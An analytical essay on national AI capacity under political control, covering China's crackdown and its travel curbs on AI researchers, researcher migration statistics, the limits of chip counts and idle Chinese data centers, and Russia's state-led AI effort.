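China was not ahead in language models before the crackdown, which some people blame for ending a Chinese lead in AI. OpenAI published GPT-3, then by far the most capable language model, about five months before regulators stopped Ant's share sale. Several large American technology companies, which had faced no such crackdown, were also behind OpenAI when it released ChatGPT in November 2022.

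The weaker claim that Chinese companies would have caught up sooner without the campaign is more believable. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance had the engineers and data centers to build large models early, and managers worried about regulators may postpone expensive research with no obvious product. But the measured losses are in the number of deals and new firms near the big platforms, and we can't infer from them how many AI researchers changed their plans.

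The other explanation is that Chinese companies recovered because the state left model-building alone. DeepSeek's history fits this fairly well. It did its most admired work before officials paid much attention to it. It then came under pressure to use Huawei's chips, its employees faced travel restrictions, and it lost its lead over other Chinese laboratories. According to ChinaTalk, those laboratories had less responsibility for proving that Chinese hardware worked and used more Nvidia chips abroad. By December 2026, Moonshot had the best open-weight model. Like China's bomb and submarine projects, DeepSeek and Moonshot worked under the same ruler but apparently faced different amounts of political pressure.

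This comparison is weaker than the nuclear one because more things besides politics could explain the outcome. DeepSeek also delayed products that would have brought in revenue, and it lost important researchers to Tencent, ByteDance and Xiaomi. ChinaTalk blames these problems as well as politics. A company that has just had an exceptional success will often do less well the next time, whatever its government does.

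The second reading fits the evidence better, as long as "left alone" refers only to research methods. The state censored the products, influenced which chips companies bought and showed in 2021 that it could ruin an industry within weeks, but it mostly let engineers decide how to build models. American chip controls probably explain more of China's remaining lag than the crackdown does, because the shortage of computing power limits every Chinese developer. Most of the crackdown's measured damage was outside AI.

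DeepSeek's plan for V5 could provide a better test. If training on Huawei's chips fails again and DeepSeek freely returns to Nvidia's, political pressure will have delayed it by some months, as it may have done in 2025. If officials make it keep using a failing system, the resemblance to Iraq will be much stronger. By then, though, the new American rule may have left DeepSeek without Nvidia chips, and outsiders would find it very hard to tell which government had caused the delay.

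## Researchers' freedom to leave and what happens when states restrict it

Engineers who dislike political pressure can resign and look for work elsewhere, which limits what a ruler can do to them. A government that wants to keep them has to pay them well, respect them and mostly leave them alone. The freedom to leave can therefore protect engineers' professional autonomy even in a country whose laws and institutions don't.

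Suppose a researcher values her job at home at 100 and an offer abroad at 120, but deducts 30 from the offer for the expense and trouble of moving and the distance from her family. Moving is then worth 90 to her, so her superiors can make her job up to 10 points worse before she leaves. If the state imposes a travel ban that raises the deduction to 100, moving is worth only 20, and her superiors can make the job up to 80 points worse.

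Officials who stop a researcher from leaving the country still can't force her to do good work. She can do the minimum, keep her best ideas to herself or avoid the projects they care about. A travel ban also leaves the domestic job market open, so DeepSeek's managers have to compete with domestic rivals for staff even if nobody can go abroad. That competition protects a researcher from a bad manager, but not from a government that puts the same pressure on every company.

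Restricting researchers' freedom to leave may also discourage others from coming. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* argues that the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia became scientific hubs partly because talented people could work there and were free to leave. It also warns that open societies can lose researchers to China, which can then stop them from leaving.

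### Where leading researchers train and work

Much of the evidence on researchers' movements comes from MacroPolo, a think tank that has since closed. It sampled authors of papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that accepts roughly a fifth to a quarter of submissions, and looked up where each had studied and worked. It used the country of a person's first degree as a rough proxy for origin. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) compares the 2019 and 2022 conferences. The Economist later applied the same method to 600 papers, with almost 4,000 authors in total, from the December 2025 conference.

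| Share of authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | 47% | 50% |
| Working at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| Working at American institutions | 59% | 42% | 32% |
| Of those with a first degree in China, share still there | about 33% | 58% | 68% |

China's share of the workforce grew because it trained more of the world's leading researchers and because more of them stayed. It trained 29 percent of all authors in 2019 and 50 percent in 2025, and the share of those who stayed rose from 33 to 68 percent. As a result, authors who trained in China and stayed there rose from about 10 percent of all authors to about 34 percent. The two changes mattered about equally. If only the share trained in China had grown, the 2025 figure would have been about 17 percent, and if only the share who stayed had grown, it would have been about 20 percent.

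Among Chinese authors with foreign graduate degrees, the share who had returned to China rose from 12 percent in 2019 to 28 percent in 2025, according to The Economist.

However, most of those who had already settled in the United States stayed there. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) looked up the 100 researchers of Chinese origin in the 2019 sample who worked at American institutions. Six years later, 87 still did, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries. This is consistent with the rising return rate, which also includes people who finished their degrees after 2019 and had less to give up by leaving.

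One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot in 2023, so the number of people who return can be a poor measure of what a country gains from them.

Conference papers are an imperfect measure of talent. The Economist points out that Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, and that China's open-weight developers may be more willing to publish. Leading American researchers increasingly work at secretive companies. Paper counts therefore probably overstate China's share of the people who build frontier models. They also leave out engineers who keep large training runs going but write few papers. NeurIPS accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 but more than 5,000 in 2025, so acceptance is less of a distinction than it was.

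Staff lists avoid some of these problems. According to a leaked list, half of the researchers at Meta's new "superintelligence" laboratory were from China. Of the 483 contributors listed for OpenAI's GPT-5, 15 percent had a degree from a Chinese institution, but the 483 include marketing and design staff.

### How the United States drives researchers away

Freedom to leave China does little for a researcher if no other country will admit her. In the example above, if visa problems raise the difficulty of moving from 30 points to 60, her superiors in China can make her job 40 points worse before she leaves, instead of 10. American immigration policy can therefore have some of the same effect as a Chinese travel ban.

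Sheehan and Zhuang describe American measures since 2018 affecting Chinese students and researchers. Officials restricted student visas and discussed banning Chinese students altogether. Visa renewals took so long that some students did not know whether they could finish their degrees. Prosecutors brought high-profile cases against Chinese researchers, and many of the cases collapsed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42 percent said they had felt racially profiled by the US government.

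Universities have come under pressure too. In 2025 Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document its researchers' ties to China. According to Gordon (2026), in *China’s decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal*, NeurIPS briefly refused papers from Chinese companies under American sanctions in March 2026. After Chinese organizations called for a boycott, it blamed a misunderstanding with its lawyers.

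Suspicion of this kind can make a good offer from China easy to accept. The AI researcher Song-Chun Zhu left the University of California, Los Angeles, for Beijing in 2020. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs, he was drawn by a lavishly funded new institute in China, and he left because in the United States his ideas had become marginal and his background drew suspicion.

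China also attracts researchers. One recruitment program, the Qiming Plan, offers more than 700,000 yuan (about $100,000) a year, research grants and help with housing. Researchers who had recently moved back told The Economist that good jobs, interesting work and being near their families outweighed long hours and fierce competition, though some still thought the United States had the stronger research environment. The pandemic also disrupted travel in the years when the share staying in China rose fastest, and the published figures can't show how much each of these causes contributed.

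Between 2019 and 2025, Xi Jinping gained personal power and regulators cracked down on several technology industries, yet a growing share of leading AI researchers stayed in China or returned. This counts against a simple version of the prediction that political control drives researchers out, which is based on Yugoslavia, whose nuclear program lost scientists after political fights. Evidently, researchers don't leave if political control doesn't interfere with their research and the main alternative to China has become less welcoming.

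### The careers of DeepSeek's authors

DeepSeek became famous for its home-grown staff. Zegart and Johnston, two researchers at Stanford University, checked how far this was true in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*. They traced the careers of the 223 people credited on the company's first five major papers, using the institutions listed on each person's publications. Their June 2026 update, published with the Hoover Institution, adds two papers and covers 356 people.

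The update found career records for 271 of the authors. Of these, 145 (53.5 percent) had worked only at Chinese institutions. Another 80 had been affiliated with an American institution at some point, and most of them were back in China. These 80 averaged 4,108 citations each, the highest average of any group in the study. Thirteen people had spent at least five years in the United States, and most of them had also returned. Longer stays did not seem to make people less likely to go back, though 13 people are too few to establish this.

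Among authors in the DeepSeek study who had worked in more than one country, 70.3 percent ended up in China. The study started with people who had worked on a Chinese company's models, so someone who moved to California and joined Google would not appear in it. The 70.3 percent is therefore not a return rate for Chinese researchers in general. It is compatible with Sheehan and Zhuang's finding that 87 percent of Chinese researchers stayed in the United States, because they started with researchers at American institutions.

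An affiliation can also reflect only a short stay. In the original study, 24 percent of the authors had American ties, but 63 percent of those had spent just one year in the United States. The Economist found that none of the core contributors to R1 had a foreign degree, yet only ten of the 31 people in the DeepSeek study's "key team" had purely Chinese careers on record. Short stays may explain the difference, since a visiting student gains foreign experience but no foreign degree. The two lists of core staff may also differ.

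China can therefore train most of the people a leading developer needs, so discouraging returnees would harm it less than it would have a decade ago. But the most cited people in the study had worked in the United States, and travel restrictions could deter people like them from returning.

### China's travel controls

China has long limited private travel by senior officials and by executives of state companies with access to confidential information, according to Reuters' *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026). Since 2025 it has extended similar controls to private AI companies. The government has published some of these rules, but others are known only from journalists' anonymous sources.

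| Date | Measure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | surrender of passports at DeepSeek | press reports |
| March 2026 | exit bans on two founders of Manus | unnamed sources |
| April 2026 | order to undo Manus's sale to Meta | official |
| May 2026 | prior approval for travel by AI staff at private firms | unnamed sources |
| July 2026 | limits on sending technical staff abroad | official |
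| September 15, 2026 | exit bans for breaking technology trade rules | official |
| September 28, 2026 | prior approval for some executives' families | unnamed sources |

Travel controls at DeepSeek began soon after the company released R1. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* describes researchers handing their passports to their employer because they might know state or commercial secrets. Some heard that this was company policy and others that it was government guidance, so it is unclear who gave the order. At about the same time, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials were warning leading AI entrepreneurs not to visit the United States. The officials feared leaks and worried that American authorities might detain someone as a bargaining chip.

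Manus makes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user with little supervision. The company started in Beijing, moved its office to Singapore in July 2025 and agreed in December to sell itself to Meta for about $2 billion. In March 2026 China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, summoned the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from Singapore to Beijing for a meeting. Officials questioned them about possible violations of foreign investment rules, then told them they could not leave China. Bloomberg Law's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) attributes this account to a Financial Times report that cites three people with knowledge of the matter. On April 27 the agency publicly ordered the sale undone.

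Bloomberg, citing sources who asked for anonymity, reported on May 26 that people doing advanced AI work at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval before traveling abroad (Bloomberg Law, *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms*, 2026). It was unclear whether the rule applied by seniority or by role (Nusca, *China restricts travel for top AI talent*, 2026). An approval requirement is milder than an exit ban, but how much milder depends on how often officials refuse, and the refusal rate is not public.

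The July measure, part of a new regulation on Chinese investment abroad, bans companies from getting around export controls by sending technical staff overseas, training people there or giving technical guidance across borders. Freshfields' *PRC's First Overarching Outbound Investment Regulation* (2026) explains that the ban applies only if the technology is under export control. A company may break the rule by sending an engineer to set up a controlled system for a foreign partner, but she does not break it by taking a holiday in Japan.

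Article 4 of the September regulation, translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), lets the commerce ministry and other departments stop a citizen from leaving the country if he has broken technology trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. It limits bans for some other offenses to three years but sets no limit for this one. Officials must give the person written reasons and explain how to challenge the decision, unless doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation. That exception could cover many of the important AI cases.

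Song and Guan, two lawyers who analyzed the regulation, conclude that officials may not ban someone from leaving just because of his occupation or employer. But the approval system that Bloomberg described covers people because of their work, so it must have some other legal basis or none at all. A Taiwanese official told Reuters that the new rules "legalize" border controls that had no legal foundation before. Taiwan's government is not a neutral observer, however, and the text of the rules does not seem to legalize the approval system.

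China's internet regulator said the September rules were aimed at illegal activity, not ordinary travelers, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). As of November 6, TIMEWELL (2026), a Japanese company that writes about the rules, had found no reported use of the exit ban for technology offenses, which may mean the ban is still mostly a threat.

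Two weeks after the regulation took effect, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips. According to a summary by the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, this was not a blanket ban, and it was unclear whether it applied to the families of everyone under restriction. Officials may have concluded that controlling the executives alone was not enough, since relatives at home give a traveler a strong reason to come back.

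### What has happened since

Supporters of such controls expect them to keep skill in the country and protect secrets. Manus is the clearest success by that standard. Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026) reports that Manus's earlier shareholders, including Tencent, bought the company back from Meta for $2 billion, and that its founders took charge again on September 1. The Chinese government had undone the sale of a company based abroad, and having two of the founders in Beijing presumably helped. But Manus's employees had already joined Meta's AI team by April, and no order could undo what Meta's engineers had learned from them. Gordon also doubts that the company was particularly strategic.

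DeepSeek has been under restriction the longest. In the Hoover Institution update, 31 people appear on all seven DeepSeek papers, including the V4 paper from April 2026, which came out 13 months after the company began collecting passports. DeepSeek seems to have kept much of its core team, although a paper can list authors who have already left. The passport collection may not be why people stayed, since they may never have wanted to leave. DeepSeek lost its lead over other Chinese developers during this period, but travel controls probably had little to do with that.

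Travel controls make some sense as a way to protect tacit knowledge, which is much of what remains secret at a company like DeepSeek that publishes its papers and model weights. But a country that trails the leaders usually has more to learn from foreign contacts than to hide. Chinese researchers can read papers and query American models without traveling, but they can't as easily learn why an experiment failed, which people are more likely to mention over dinner at a conference than to write down.

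Critics predict that the controls will deter returnees and persuade ambitious people to leave early. Damien Ma, the director of the research center Carnegie China, said shortly before the May report that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent. According to the Ukrainian site Internetua, Bloomberg wrote in September that researchers with global ambitions may have to choose early in their careers between staying and leaving. Gordon expects some founders to set up abroad from the beginning. The controls do give people a reason to leave as students, before they become important enough for the state to restrict them.

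A returnee also has to trust the government for as long as he stays. The weapons scientists Yao Tongbin and Deng Jiaxian went back to China after 1949 and were persecuted during the Cultural Revolution, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs. Nothing comparable is happening to AI researchers now, but someone who gives up the freedom to leave accepts the risk that politics will change, and may want a higher salary in return.

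The available figures can't yet confirm these forecasts because they predate the May restrictions. The Economist's data end in December 2025, and the last paper in the DeepSeek study dates from April 2026. The Next Web reports an earlier decline, with the number of AI specialists moving to the United States down 89 percent since 2017. Moonshot released two strong models after May, but it had hired and trained most of the people who built them earlier, so both sides would have predicted its success in the first few months.

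Even the NeurIPS conference of December 2026 will provide little evidence, because authors submit their papers about six months in advance. The conferences of 2027 and 2028 should be more useful. If the critics are right, the share of foreign-trained Chinese researchers who return should fall below its 2025 level of 28 percent, and more students should leave straight after their first degree. A fall in the share who return would be especially strong evidence if the United States remained unwelcoming, since American policy alone would push the share up. If the share kept rising, the controls might still be doing harm, but better jobs in China could be outweighing it.

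The same controls would be riskier for a state with fewer researchers to spare, such as Russia, which has already lost many of its engineers, or the Gulf monarchies, which depend on recruiting foreigners.

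## Why counting chips misjudges a state's AI capacity

Comparisons of national AI capacity usually start with chips, because outsiders can count them more easily than they can judge how good a country's AI researchers are or how freely they work. A count overstates capacity if many of the chips stand idle or can't work together, and understates it if the country also rents computers abroad, smuggles chips in or has learned to manage with fewer.

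### From chips to a training run

Four numbers determine how much calculation goes into a training run:

training compute = chips in one connected cluster × peak operations per second per chip × utilization × seconds

A cluster is a group of chips linked by a network fast enough for them to train one model together. Utilization here means the share of their peak speed that the chips reach. They lose the rest while waiting for data or for one another, or while recovering from faults.

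Suppose a company and a state each own 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100. Each trains a model for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. The utilization figures are assumptions.

| | Company | State |
|---|---|---|
| Chips owned | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Chips in largest working cluster | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Utilization | 40% | 25% |
| Operations in 90 days | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 1.9 × 10²⁵ |

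The state gets one sixteenth as much training as the company from the same total number of chips, because its cluster is a tenth the size and its utilization is lower by a factor of 1.6. To match the company's training run, the state would have to use its cluster continuously for almost four years.

Researchers could still use the state's other 90,000 chips for experiments or to answer users' requests. The state may also be able to enlarge its cluster. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimates that replacing a poor network usually costs 10 to 20 percent of the price of the whole system. It also notes that Google DeepMind and OpenAI have trained large models on chips at several sites. A small working cluster therefore often reflects poor organization that a competent operator could fix.

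### What analysts count

Chip sellers often don't disclose exact sales, so analysts work them out from financial reports and industry estimates, as The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* explains. They then convert different chips into "H100-equivalents" by comparing peak speeds. This conversion can mislead because peak speed matters less for answering users than for training models. Nvidia's H20 has about a seventh of the H100's peak speed but handles some kinds of request about as well.

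Many announced data centers don't exist yet. Pilz and colleagues found about 830,000 H100 and H200 chips in AI supercomputers that were running by March 2025 and another 920,000 H100s in planned ones, so including the planned systems would have more than doubled the count. But companies also keep many systems secret, and the dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity.

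Power supply is a good guide to AI computing capacity when an analyst knows that a site is full of AI chips. Epoch AI converted the power capacity that OpenAI disclosed into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. The method works badly for a whole country. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts China's data center capacity at more than 24 gigawatts, over two-fifths of the American figure. But all the AI chips in Epoch AI's worldwide count in January 2026 needed only a little over 10 gigawatts, so much of the Chinese capacity must be empty or hold ordinary servers.

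Spending figures have the opposite bias. Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that Chinese technology companies spend much less on data centers than American ones partly because they rely heavily on state-backed centers.

Official totals are hard to interpret. China had 1.59 million petaflops of AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to a government report summarized in Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). That equals 1.59 million of the chips in the example above. But a chip calculates about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with more precise 16-bit ones, and Chinese announcements often don't specify which precision they use. The official total for June 2024 was just over 76,000 petaflops, according to Liu (2024) in *智能算力年增速达65% 中国智算中心建设提速*. It had grown by 65 percent in the previous year, then rose about 21-fold in eighteen months.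 Purchases alone could hardly explain such a jump, so officials probably changed how they count.

Estimates of China's share of the world total differ accordingly:

| Estimate | What it covers | China's share |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, end of 2025 | Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips bought by Chinese customers | just over 5% |
| ChinaTalk, 2026 | chips bought, smuggled, made in China or rented abroad | about 14% |
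| Pilz and colleagues, March 2025 | publicly known AI supercomputers in China | 15% |
| Wu Hequan, September 2026 | "computing capacity", apparently of every kind | 21% |

The lowest figure comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. The highest comes from a remark by Wu, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, reported in Li (2026), *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*. The 14 percent follows from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which estimates that China can use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, out of 20 million worldwide. If we keep only ChinaTalk's figures for legal imports and Huawei chips, the share drops to about 6 percent, close to Epoch AI's. The two estimates therefore differ mainly in what they include.

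### China's idle data centers

The best-known figures on China's data center boom come from Caiwei Chen's March 2025 investigation in MIT Technology Review, *China built hundreds of AI data centers to catch the AI boom*, which drew them from Chinese sources. KZ Consulting, a market research firm, counted more than 500 data center projects announced in 2023 and 2024. A state-affiliated industry association said at least 150 new centers were finished by the end of 2024. The news outlets Jiazi Guangnian and 36Kr reported that up to 80 percent of the new computing capacity was unused.

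The 80 percent figure is much weaker than the other two. "Up to" makes it a maximum, not an average, and MIT Technology Review was repeating other outlets' reports. "Unused" could also mean anything from chips nobody had installed to chips a customer had rented but seldom ran.

Four months later, a Reuters report carried by Malay Mail (2025) cited four sources who put utilization at around 20 to 30 percent. These sources may have been repeating figures they had read, so the report may not be independent confirmation. Their percentages also describe how much of the capacity was in use at all, whereas the 40 percent in the example above is the share of its peak speed that a chip reaches while running, so the two are not comparable. The utilization rate below 5 percent in The Star's *Tech war* (2024) refers to ordinary processors in privately held servers, not to AI chips.

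Government records are better evidence that officials had built too much. Reuters found in procurement documents that state investment in computing centers rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024. Project cancellations rose from 11 in 2023 to more than 100 in the eighteen months before July 2025. In a November 2025 report, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state think tank, acknowledged that use varied widely between centers and that those built by local governments or state-owned investors needed to become more useful. It had little reason to exaggerate the problem. Idle capacity was common, but nobody outside the government can say what share of total capacity was idle.

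### A shortage beside the surplus

Demand for AI services in China then rose from 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024 to 140 trillion in March 2026, according to official figures reported by the state broadcaster CGTN (2026). The same report attributes over 120 trillion tokens a day to ByteDance's assistant Doubao. That would leave very little for every other service, so the two figures may not use the same method. Even a large error would not change the conclusion that demand rose.

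In April 2026, AI developers and cloud companies were limiting access and raising prices because they had too few chips, according to Caixin's *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services* (2026). Alibaba stopped selling its basic package for programmers, and the more expensive one often sold out.

Some machines stayed idle despite the shortage. In July, the technology journalist Liang (2026) reported in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* that advanced chips were scarce while some weaker ones remained underused. At a conference in November, Zheng Zheng, a manager at a Shanghai computing company, described the same combination of surplus and shortage, according to Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*. The claim that 80 percent of new capacity is idle is therefore out of date for China as a whole,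 but parts of the surplus remained despite a boom in demand that should have absorbed it.

### Why the machines stood idle

Local officials gained from starting projects, much as the officials who approved HSMC's chip factory did. A project manager at a server company told Reuters that local governments and investors built without considering real demand because they expected the state and its companies to become customers. Xi Jinping criticized this in July 2025, asking whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles, according to Bloomberg Law's *Xi Questions Local Officials on EV, AI Plans in Rare Rebuke* (2025). Engadget's *Xi Jinping warns against China's overinvestment in EVs and AI* adds that he objected to officials who rush projects through and leave before the consequences appear.

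This differs from Iraq's nuclear program because nobody at the top seems to have told the data centers' engineers how to work, and because Xi, unlike Saddam Hussein, knew something was wrong. But the state planning agency began a national review only in 2025, although the building boom had started in 2022. The agency then barred local governments from small computing projects and planned to require new centers to have a buyer for their computing power in advance.

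Location was another problem. The "Eastern Data, Western Computing" program, which began in 2022, encouraged data centers in western China, where energy is cheap, to serve customers in the east. Planners wanted signals to take no more than 20 milliseconds by 2025, but many western centers missed that target. Such delays hardly matter for training, because the chips exchange data mostly with one another. However, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology says that training a large general-purpose model requires a cluster of about 10,000 advanced chips, and that small and medium-sized centers are suitable only for smaller models, further training and answering requests. A small center in the far west could therefore lack the chips to train a large model and be too far from customers for some of the services it could otherwise provide.

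Many centers also mixed Nvidia's chips with Chinese ones, which run different software. Chips that train a model together exchange results at every step, so the faster ones wait for the slower ones even if engineers get the software to work. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* adds that Huawei's chips tended to have many defects and went to many developers in small lots. This made it harder to assemble a large cluster. American chip controls contributed to the problem by making it difficult to buy one good type of chip in large numbers.

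Data Center Knowledge's *China's Hectic AI Rollout Has Left Data Centers Idling* (2024) cites Chinese media investigations that found some operators lacked the skills to run AI chips. An ordinary data center operator rents out space, power and cooling, and the customer does the rest. Training a model also requires people who can keep thousands of chips working together and quickly find the faulty ones. Officials could buy the hardware within a budget year, but they could not hire enough people with this experience for hundreds of centers at once.

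Anyone who infers a state's AI capacity from its chip purchases risks the mistake that American analysts made about Libya's nuclear centrifuges. But Libya had no domestic company that could take over its centrifuges, whereas a Chinese city can rent out idle chips to a competent developer if the chips are modern enough. It has to do so quickly, because idle chips soon fall behind newer ones, while centrifuges keep much of their value in storage. The speed of the chips in leading AI supercomputers rose about 1.6-fold a year between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, a chip that was once among the best has about a quarter of the speed of the newest ones after three idle years.

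### What hardware counts leave out

More than half of ChinaTalk's total consists of chips that Chinese companies smuggled in or rented abroad.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Computers rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

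Smuggling estimates are so uncertain that one news report can change them. ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after news broke of an alleged plot to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China. Trade statistics provide a rough check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling could explain the difference, though the two countries may also have classified goods differently.

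Estimates of rented computing power vary even more. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies could be using between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The American rule of November 2026 may reduce this supply, so a country's rented capacity can shrink suddenly, unlike the chips it owns.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* makes an independent estimate by adding up the computing power needed to train and run China's models, and again gets about 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk warns that both estimates could be wrong by similar amounts.

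Counting by ownership would also make two of the world's leading AI developers, the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic, appear to have little capacity. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* notes that both mostly rent their computers.

Even a perfect count of available chips would not show how much a developer gets out of each operation. DeepSeek reportedly has about a twentieth of the computing power of the American leaders. The largest AI supercomputers doubled in performance every nine months between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, the leaders themselves had as much computing power as DeepSeek a little over three years earlier. If hardware alone determined quality, DeepSeek's April 2026 model would have been about as good as the models of early 2023, but it was far better.

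Better training methods explain much of the difference, since everyone can now get more from the same computing power than in 2023. But they narrow the gap between two developers only when the weaker one has a method the stronger one lacks. Distillation, however, mainly helps followers. If the state in the example needed five times less computing power because of it, its sixteenfold disadvantage would shrink to about threefold. That would help it match an existing model but not produce a better one.

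### Better indicators

Zheng proposed judging a computing center by three rates: how many of its chips are installed, how many of those have customers, and how many are steadily completing useful work. He considers the last one the most important. Few states publish it, so outsiders have to combine several kinds of evidence:

- the largest single cluster that has completed a long training run, and how many chips it kept working
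- the number of days between signing a contract for a computing center and running the first real job on it
- rental prices, waiting lists and rationing, which reveal shortages that official totals hide
- how much of the computing power is in other countries, and who could cut it off
- how the country's models score on private tests, and whether its developers trained them from scratch

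## Russian AI development under Putin

China built data centers it could not fill, whereas Russian developers can hardly buy advanced chips. Russia is still the clearest current example of a personalist ruler making AI a national goal. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, yet nine years later no Russian company is close to the frontier. Personal rule may have caused this failure, but Russia also lost its chip suppliers and many of its engineers within months of invading Ukraine in February 2022, which would have set back AI development under any government.

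### The strategy and the people in charge

Russia adopted a national AI strategy in October 2019 and updated it in February 2024. The strategy is more modest than Putin's speeches. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that the strategy acknowledges Russia's limited access to computing power and concentrates on applying methods that other countries have developed. The strategy aims to raise national computing capacity from 0.073 exaflops to 1 exaflop (10¹⁸ operations per second) by 2030. One exaflop would take about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at the precision common in AI, or perhaps 15,000 if the target refers to the more precise arithmetic of traditional supercomputers. China's official total is already more than 1,500 times the target.

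On November 26, 2026, Putin called for another update to Russia's national AI strategy. Luan's *普京：俄需更新2036年前人工智能国家战略* (2026) reports that Putin wants mobile devices in Russia to offer a choice of AI models that includes Russian ones, and wants private investors to help the state build data centers. According to RBC's *Путин пересмотрел свои слова о «властелине мира» в сфере ИИ* (2026), Putin also softened his 2017 remark that the leader in AI would rule the world, saying that even the newest models do not guarantee superiority.

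Sberbank, the country's largest lender, is state-controlled and leads the national AI effort. It develops the GigaChat models and hosts the annual conference where Putin speaks about AI. At the end of 2024 he told the government and Sberbank to work more closely with China. The other main developer is the search company Yandex, which makes YandexGPT and the newer Alice AI. In 2024 its Dutch parent company sold the Russian business to a group of Russian investors. The parent kept several ventures abroad and became Nebius, which rents out AI computing power.

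Putin has added more central oversight. In November 2025 he announced an "AI headquarters" to direct the use of AI across industries and regions, and in February 2026 he created a presidential AI commission. Maxim Oreshkin, Putin's deputy chief of staff, and Dmitry Grigorenko, a deputy prime minister, chaired the commission's July meeting. Three ministers, Sberbank's chief executive German Gref and an adviser to Yandex's chief executive also took part (the Kremlin's *Meeting of the Commission on the Development of Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, 2026). In November 2026 Putin replaced Grigorenko with another deputy prime minister, Dmitry Chernyshenko (Vesti's *Путин включил Чернышенко в состав комиссии по вопросам ИИ вместо Григоренко*, 2026). The Russian government counts 89 regions, and each has an AI commission under the region's leader (Moskva News Agency's *Комиссии по ИИ созданы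 в 89 регионах России*).

Putin's daughter Katerina Tikhonova heads the AI institute at Moscow State University, which opened a separate AI faculty in April 2026.

### How good the models are

Alexander Vedyakhin, Sberbank's first deputy chief executive, said in a November 2025 interview that a preview of the bank's GigaChat Ultra was on par with ChatGPT 5.0, which OpenAI had released three months earlier (Fabrichnaya and Bryanski, 2025, *New AI club to bestow nuclear-like power, says Russian tech boss*). He also said Russia was six to nine months behind the United States and China, which does not quite fit the first claim. He cited no test scores for either claim.

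Other estimates are much less favorable. One published in December 2025 on the website of a government-founded AI center at Russia's Higher School of Economics put the country three to five years behind in generative AI, according to Sokolov's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI*.

The best independent evidence on Russian models comes from LM Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In early 2025, Sberbank's best model ranked 12th of 44 and Yandex's ranked 17th, according to *As DeepSeek Rises, Russia Falls Behind On AI* (Dobrynin, 2025). By the end of that year, the top Russian model ranked 25th on the site's Russian-language list, behind older versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by To Vima. The two lists may have covered different models, so the size of the fall is uncertain.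 Users also favor answers with a pleasant style, not only correct ones. Still, 25th place is a poor result, because Russian models should have an advantage in Russian.

Conventional test scores also suggest a lag of more than a year. In late 2024 GigaChat MAX scored 80 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. American models had reached that score more than a year earlier, according to *Russian AI Struggles in Its Own Language* (Dubow, 2025). In 2026 the exile newspaper Novaya Gazeta Europe found that GigaChat failed some fairly basic tasks. The summary of its tests in *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (bne IntelliNews, 2026) does not give the number of questions, so the tests are weaker evidence than the votes.

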